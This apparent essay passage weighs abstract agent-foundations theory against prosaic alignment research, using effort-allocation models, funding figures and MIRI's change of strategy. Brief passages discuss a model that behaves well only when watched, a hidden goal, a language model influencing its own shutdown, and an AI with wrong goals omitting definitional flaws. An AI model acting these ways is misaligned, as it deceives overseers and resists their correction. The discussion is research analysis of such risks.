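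In June 2026 another participant in the debate argued that it makes no sense to say agent foundations "needs more empirical grounding". On this view, a self-contained theory of agency would no more need experiments than computability theory needs physical computers. If no such theory exists, experiments can't make the project work, and researchers should drop the confused question and study whatever real ones remain. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* points out that nobody has proved the project impossible, and suggests that trying to do so might at least reveal new directions.

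This argument is about whether the theory can be true on its own terms, but premise 3 needs more than that. Someone who wants to use a theory to make AI safer has to check that it describes AI. Thornley's theorem is valid whatever experiments find, but only an experiment could show that Qwen still had an average probability of 0.30 of influencing its shutdown.

A self-contained theory of agents may also exist but contain too little to solve alignment. The theory of evolution may be a similar case. Natural selection works wherever things make imperfect copies of themselves and some copies do better than others, but to predict how bacteria will respond to an antibiotic, biologists also have to know a lot about bacteria.

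One commenter on *Agent foundations* suspected that agents might be more like other complex systems. Researchers can prove some neat things about such systems, but they also have to observe and simulate them. They often learn what needs explaining from surprising observations. For example, biologists noticed that an animal's energy use rises with its size in a regular way, and a physicist and two ecologists later derived the pattern from how blood vessels branch.

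The evidence so far fits this middle position best. It seems generally true that very competent agents must understand their surroundings, and that an agent with ordinary preferences about being switched off has a reason to interfere with the switch. But a developer can't use either claim to predict what a particular training run will produce.

### Learning theory and the structure of data

Some researchers work between these extremes by studying learning systems mathematically without tying the results to one model. AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for guarantees about agents that could run on today's largest computers, rather than about idealized learners such as Solomonoff inductors. Such agents would need a practical way to favor simpler explanations so that they could plan in a reasonable amount of time. *Learning Theory* also calls on researchers to find a measurable sign that a model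 is hiding a goal different from the one it was trained on, and to predict how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it on something else.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers need to understand how patterns in data shape the structure inside a network. Developers align language models mostly by choosing what to train them on, but two networks can do equally well on the same data while working in quite different ways, and they may then behave differently in new situations. The paper argues that testing can't rule this out for systems that people use everywhere.

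They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. Krakovna and Kramár assumed that all solutions that fit the training are equally likely. Singular learning theory instead estimates how strongly a learner would favour one solution over another. For a Bayesian learner, which gives each solution a probability based on the evidence, the cost of solution *u* after *n* training examples is approximately

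cost(u) = n × loss(u) + λ(u) × log n

The learner favours the solution with the lower penalty, which depends on loss and λ. The loss measures how badly a solution fits the data, and λ (unrelated to Thornley's reward) measures how complicated it is. Suppose the solution developers want has a λ of 30, while a misaligned solution has a λ of 10 but a loss 0.01 higher.

| Training examples | Advantage of the intended solution's better fit | Advantage of the misaligned solution's simplicity | Favoured solution |
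|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Misaligned |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Misaligned |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | Intended |

So even if the training data correctly favours the behaviour developers want, a learner may settle on something simpler and worse until it has seen enough examples. If the two solutions fitted the data equally well, the learner would settle on the simpler one however many examples it saw. This could happen with a model that behaves well only when there are signs that people are watching, if the training data never includes a situation in which it would behave badly.

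The mathematics describes Bayesian learning, which doesn't always reach the same solution as gradient descent. Experiments on small language models suggest the mathematics is still a useful guide to how structure develops during training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that a full theory may be very hard to find, but don't think that makes it unnecessary.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because, unlike in pretraining, the model's behaviour affects what it learns from next. AISI lists extending the theory to cover this as an open problem. For now, the theory is better suited to pretraining than to the outcome-based training that has renewed worry about goal-directed systems.

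## How should effort be divided between the two kinds of research?

People who accept that abstract theory could make AI safer still have to decide how many researchers should work on it. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that prosaic alignment should probably be the field's largest focus. He put the chance that known techniques would lead to artificial general intelligence at more than 10 per cent, and thought this was high enough to justify that focus.

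### Christiano's case for starting with known methods

Christiano's argument relies heavily on timing. If known techniques are enough, advanced AI could arrive fairly soon, before many people have worked on alignment, so each hour of work would make more difference. He guessed that if advanced AI came within 15 years, an hour of work would be perhaps ten times as valuable as if it came later.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that known techniques produce advanced AI within 15 years, and a 90 per cent chance that something else produces it later. If work on the early case counts ten times as much, the two cases have weights of

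early: 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

late: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The early case therefore deserves slightly more attention, although it is nine times less likely.

Christiano puts a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing a future system's design. The limit assumes that they can work on the most likely design, so it is less reassuring if the system comes from a paradigm nobody has discovered yet. Method-independent theory is meant for that case.

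Some MIRI researchers told Christiano that aligning a prosaic system was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, since the argument has to cover everything anyone might try. If they were right, he added, people needed to know soon, because nobody could catch up on alignment after building such a system, and so avoiding catastrophe would require countries and companies to coordinate. Work on prosaic alignment would therefore be valuable even if it only produced strong evidence of failure.

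An estimate of 10 per cent would be very low today, when many prominent researchers expect known methods to be nearly enough. But Christiano's argument supports making prosaic alignment the largest focus, not the only one.

### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's research

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to estimate how useful one part of MIRI's theory, called highly reliable agent design, would be. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it, but he was more convinced by the simple argument that people who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even a minor mistake could be catastrophic.

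| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI | About 25 per cent |
| A mature theory would help significantly if people did little other alignment research | About 20 per cent |
| A mature theory would help significantly, given the other research people are likely to do | About 10 per cent |

Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Practical systems would also have to approximate the theory, and the approximations might lose the properties that made it attractive. Much of his remaining hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the systems of 2017.

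Dewey also expected a promising theory to have more supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and had consulted its own technical advisers. The reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual way of writing explained this poor reception. He thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers supported it. Several philosophers who had studied it seriously agreed with him, but he had no similar evidence for the rest of the programme.

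Dewey had more hope for training AI to reason in ways that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The system wouldn't need to understand people perfectly. As Christiano had pointed out, even a vague understanding is enough to guess that the user doesn't want to be killed, and a system that understands that much can ask about the rest.

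Companies later built systems that reason in readable steps, but not quite as Dewey hoped. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have approved of the reasoning. Dewey's doubts about MIRI's theory have held up better, since developers still don't use it to describe or design their leading systems.

Nate Soares replied that MIRI worried less about tiny bugs than about early choices that look harmless and are very hard to reverse. One example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still causing security flaws. Soares thought that if an AI project had a serious flaw, the system would most likely just not work. Another likely outcome was that the team would see the misalignment but be unable to fix it in a reasonable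 time. He thought an understanding of how to direct a system's reasoning would be especially hard to develop late in a project.

Soares also said that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas researchers already used. He considered Bayesian probability a better example of useful theory. This is a fair answer to the complaint that basic theory never helps AI, but it doesn't show that MIRI's particular theory would help, which is what Dewey was estimating.

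Dewey still didn't want to stop funding the research. He thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view a credence as low as 1 per cent, because he respected its researchers' judgement. Other funders were also likely to neglect the work, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a difference, but supporting it would do less to attract new people to AI safety. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence about whether the approach worked, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

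### A simple model of the split

To divide effort using such estimates, we need to know how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 10, 100 or 1,000 years of one researcher's work. Going from 10 years to 100 then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000, so the chance rises roughly with the logarithm of effort.

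Let *x* be the share of effort that goes to method-independent theory, so that research on current methods gets 1 − *x*. Let *p* be the chance that current methods lead to advanced AI, and let *c* be the usefulness of theory if they do. To keep the model simple, give research on current methods a usefulness of 1 if those methods lead to advanced AI and 0 if they don't. Give theory a usefulness of 1 if methods change. The expected value is then

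V = p × [log(1 − x) + c × log x] + (1 − p) × log x

The best split is the one at which moving a researcher from either kind of work to the other would gain nothing:

p / (1 − x) = (1 − p + pc) / x

which gives

x = (1 − p + pc) / (1 + pc)

This amounts to dividing effort in proportion to expected usefulness. If *p* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.1, research on current methods has an expected usefulness of 0.8. Theory has an expected usefulness of 0.28, with 0.2 from the case where methods change and 0.08 from the case where they don't. Theory's share of the effort is therefore 0.28 / 1.08, or about 26 per cent.

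| Chance that current methods lead to advanced AI (*p*) | Theory's share if *c* = 0 | If *c* = 0.1 | If *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 per cent | 52 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 0.8 | 20 per cent | 26 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 0.95 | 5 per cent | 13 per cent | 36 per cent |

The more confident people are in current methods, the more *c* matters. Someone who puts *p* at 0.95 would give theory 5 per cent of the effort if we learned nothing from it about trained networks, but over a third if it were half as useful as research on the networks themselves.

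The dispute about reasoning models is largely about *c*. If outcome-based reinforcement learning turns language models into consistent goal-pursuers, theory about such agents describes the systems companies are building, even if methods never change again. The value of *c* is roughly the chance that theory describes these systems multiplied by how much it would help if it did. Suppose it would then be a fifth as useful as research on current methods. If new experiments raised the chance that it describes reasoning models from 20 to 80 per cent, *c* would rise only from 0.04 to 0.16, and theory's share of effort from 22 to 29 per cent. The same experiments would also show that researchers can now study goal pursuit directly, which would make research on current methods more useful too.

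The model overstates the value of theory by assuming that it would be fully useful if methods changed. If theory were only a tenth as useful as current-method research whether or not methods changed, its share at *p* = 0.8 would be 11 per cent. Many of the objections to its results are reasons to choose a fraction that low. The model also understates the value of current-method research, since some of today's techniques would probably work on new kinds of system. This matters less, because if half the value carried over, theory's share at *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1 would fall only from 26 to 24 per cent.

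Nobody has measured *p* or *c*, so these percentages rest on guesses. Under the model, though, a moderate mistake does little harm. If the best share is 26 per cent and the field gives theory 43 per cent, it does as well as a perfectly divided field that is about 6 per cent smaller. Giving theory only 5 per cent is worse, equivalent to losing more than a fifth of all researchers. The second loss is so large partly because logarithmic returns make the first few people in any area extremely valuable, which may not be true of a problem that needs a large team.

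### How does timing affect the split?

The model treats all work as if it happened at once. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the timing of research on existential risk can change its value by a factor of ten or more. One reason, which he called nearsightedness, is that people working on a distant threat may choose the wrong problem or approach. They may also work on a problem that others would solve anyway or that later tools would make easier. Ord thought that early research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. He recommended spending more of the early years on choosing directions, building skills and attracting people.

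Theory that doesn't depend on current methods is meant to avoid some of this nearsightedness, but MIRI's early plans for AI built partly from scratch showed that it can't avoid all of it.

Ord also gave a reason to start early, which he called serial depth. The tenth floor of a skyscraper can't be started until the ninth is finished, however many builders there are. Theory may be similar, because researchers need a good definition before they can prove anything useful about it, and a theorem before they can base a training method on it. About three years passed between Thornley's 2023 argument about gaps in preferences and tests of a related training method on language models. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

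Theory that needs ten years of such steps won't help if dangerous AI arrives in three. Short timelines therefore favour research on current methods, both because dangerous AI is more likely to be built with those methods and because there is less time to finish anything else. Cotton-Barratt adds that people preparing for early AI may have to make assumptions about what it will be like to solve at least some cases, while with more time a more comprehensive approach might be better.

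He compared the value of preparing for AI within 20 years with that of preparing for it 20 to 70 years away. His estimates came from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who typically thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. But they thought work done at the time was 1.5 times as well aimed if AI came early, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as many resources. The relative value of preparing for early AI was therefore

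0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

This assumes that present work has no effect on how much others do later. In a second model, work attracts more work, so that increasing the total by 1 per cent today keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. A small effort then grows most in the area with the least work so far. The researchers typically thought that early AI had received a third as much work as later AI, which gives

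0.22 × 3 = 0.66

In the second model, preparing for later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the true figure to fall between the two models' results, and warned that the answer could depend on whose estimates he used. The second model supports theoretical work only if today's theorists attract others, and Dewey questions the value of MIRI's work partly because he doubts this will happen.

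We can include timing in the simple model by adjusting *p*. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that advanced AI arrives within 15 years, and that the chance it comes from current methods is 90 per cent if it arrives by then and 50 per cent if it arrives later. Then *p* is 0.62, and with *c* at 0.1, theory's share is 42 per cent. If we count early scenarios ten times as much, as Christiano did, *p* rises to 0.82 and theory's share falls to 24 per cent.

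These calculations assume a fixed amount of effort. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. Higher spending could benefit both kinds of research.

### What else does the model leave out?

What one person should work on depends on what everyone else is doing, as well as on the best split for the whole field. Suppose theory should get 26 per cent of the effort but gets 5 per cent. Under logarithmic returns, an additional theorist is worth more than six times as much as an additional researcher on current methods. If theory's expected usefulness is 0.1 rather than 0.28, the theorist is still worth more than twice as much. Neglect can therefore be a good reason to work on something that looks fairly unpromising, but not if it is neglected because experts correctly judge that it won't work.

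A mathematician who would be a poor experimenter may do more good in theory even if the field already has enough theorists. Such differences in skill mostly affect who should do each kind of work, rather than how many people should do it.

Both kinds of research can also fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. If their chances are independent, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if both succeed whenever governments give researchers enough time and fail otherwise, that chance is only 20 per cent. Dividing effort between them would then be no safer than choosing one, and it might be better to put some of that effort into getting researchers more time.

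Some alignment research also makes AI more powerful, and the model leaves out this risk. Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because of it. But research on current methods can also have this effect. Learning from human preferences began partly as safety research, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT a useful product. A method-independent result may be less dangerous in this way, but only while nobody can apply it, which also means it isn't useful yet.

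### Why did MIRI stop putting research first?

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Its founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on agent foundations from 2013, then on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In 2020 Soares wrote that this newer research had "largely failed".

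MIRI began to reduce its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved towards communications and governance in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes public communication and policy change as the organization's new top priority. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. They were also more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, because after ChatGPT's release policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

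MIRI's agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or making it a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella.

This doesn't favor research on current methods, because MIRI expected both kinds of research to be too slow. It thought that most of the field was working on the wrong problems or assuming away the hardest ones. Its view is close to the situation Christiano described in 2016, in which alignment proves infeasible and people have to rely on coordination. But MIRI based that view on its judgment of how slowly research was going, not on strong evidence that the problem couldn't be solved.

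One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would give up research that could use the extra time. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought people should use any extra time to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced.

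One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities, writing that research was still the organisation's main advantage in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a commentary service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction.

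### Who does the work now?

Agent foundations has continued without a large organisation behind it. After the team left MIRI, one supporter was trying to arrange a legal home for its members, probably an umbrella organisation in which each would follow their own agenda. A researcher who planned to continue this work set up a Patreon page so people could fund it directly. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported continuing work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world, and was splitting this work off from its other activities.

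The largest recent funder of alignment theory may be the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects from over 800 applications. That is under 8% of applications and an average of about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and that the projects are spread across eight countries.

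UK AISI chose research areas that it thought the safety community underrated, and the projects don't divide neatly into the two kinds of research. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what the systems should be allowed to remember. Much of that could apply whatever the architecture. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. Their work assumes that developers will keep training neural networks. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is working on a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to be as little like an agent as possible, checks them.

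The fund's learning theory agenda also leans towards deep learning. AISI asks, for example, why some learning rates and batch sizes work better than others, and whether there are critical periods in training after which certain behaviours become hard to change. So a fund can spend heavily on alignment theory without spending much on agent foundations.

Funding may not continue at this rate. The institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

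The available figures give only a rough idea of how the field is divided:

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIRI's yearly spending, 2019–2023, on all activities | $5.4 million to $7.7 million |
| MIRI's projected spending for 2024, after it changed priorities | $5.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy's funding of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 | About $12 million |
| First round of the Alignment Project | £27 million |
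| People working on evaluations of AI systems in 2024 | Over 100 full-time |

The first two figures come from MIRI and the third from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) gives the estimate for evaluations, which it describes as a way to measure risk rather than a solution to any of the classic alignment problems. The shallow reviews are useful for seeing who works on what, but they aren't precise. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects.

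We can't calculate theory's share from these figures, because they cover different activities and some of the money is probably counted twice. But MIRI had only three researchers in 2015, and in 2024 it spent most of its money on other purposes. Agent foundations therefore probably gets much less than the 26 per cent in the example, and perhaps less than the model's 11 per cent for a theory of doubtful usefulness. If so, a small increase could be worthwhile even for people who doubt the programme, provided the money goes to work that researchers can eventually test on real systems.

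### Would AI that proves theorems change the balance?

If AI systems can do much of the mathematics, a few theorists could produce results that used to take a large group many years. One reader who objected to the closure of MIRI's team wanted this kind of research to be ready for when AI could help with it. But Ord's point about later tools suggests waiting until those tools are available.

Faster theory doesn't by itself justify a larger share for theory. In the simple model, theory adds value in proportion to log x. If AI makes each theorist ten times as productive, this becomes

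log(10x) = log 10 + log x

The extra log 10 is the same whatever *x* is, so the best split doesn't change. AI would change the split by making theory more useful relative to experiments, for example by producing results that people would never have reached. AI systems can write code and run experiments, so research on current methods would speed up too.

The gain also depends on how much of the work consists of proofs. Suppose a theorist spends 30 per cent of a project proving theorems and 70 per cent deciding what to prove. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times as fast, the whole project becomes only

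1 / (0.70 + 0.30/100) ≈ 1.4

times as fast. If proofs took up 90 per cent of the time, it would become about nine times as fast.

In agent foundations, choosing the right definitions is often harder than proving theorems about them. Utility indifference, for example, gives an agent no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. A better prover wouldn't have fixed this, because the theorem was about the wrong property. Similarly, the engineer in Wentworth's example could prove any number of theorems about correlation and still leak her secret.

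People could use an AI to look for flaws in definitions as well as to prove theorems. It could search for an agent that satisfies a proposed definition of corrigibility but still does something its programmers would hate. People can easily recognise some of these failures, such as the broken button, once someone points them out, so a fast search for counterexamples could save years. It would help less with failures that people can't recognise, which are more likely when the definition has to cover systems much more capable than the people who wrote it.

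It is also harder to trust an AI's definitions than its proofs. A simple program can check every step of a formal proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, but no program can check whether a formal definition of "manipulation" includes everything people mean by the word. If the AI has the wrong goals, it has no reason to point out what the definition leaves out. Soares and Fallenstein gave the same warning about leaving alignment to AI in general.

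Theorists have reason to work on definitions now and leave long proofs until later. A clear statement of what a safe system must do would be useful to anyone with an AI that can do the mathematics, and developing such a statement may take years, however many people are hired. Researchers can test whether AI helps with definitions by giving human theorists and AI systems the same new proposals for shutdown or oversight and comparing how many real loopholes each group finds.
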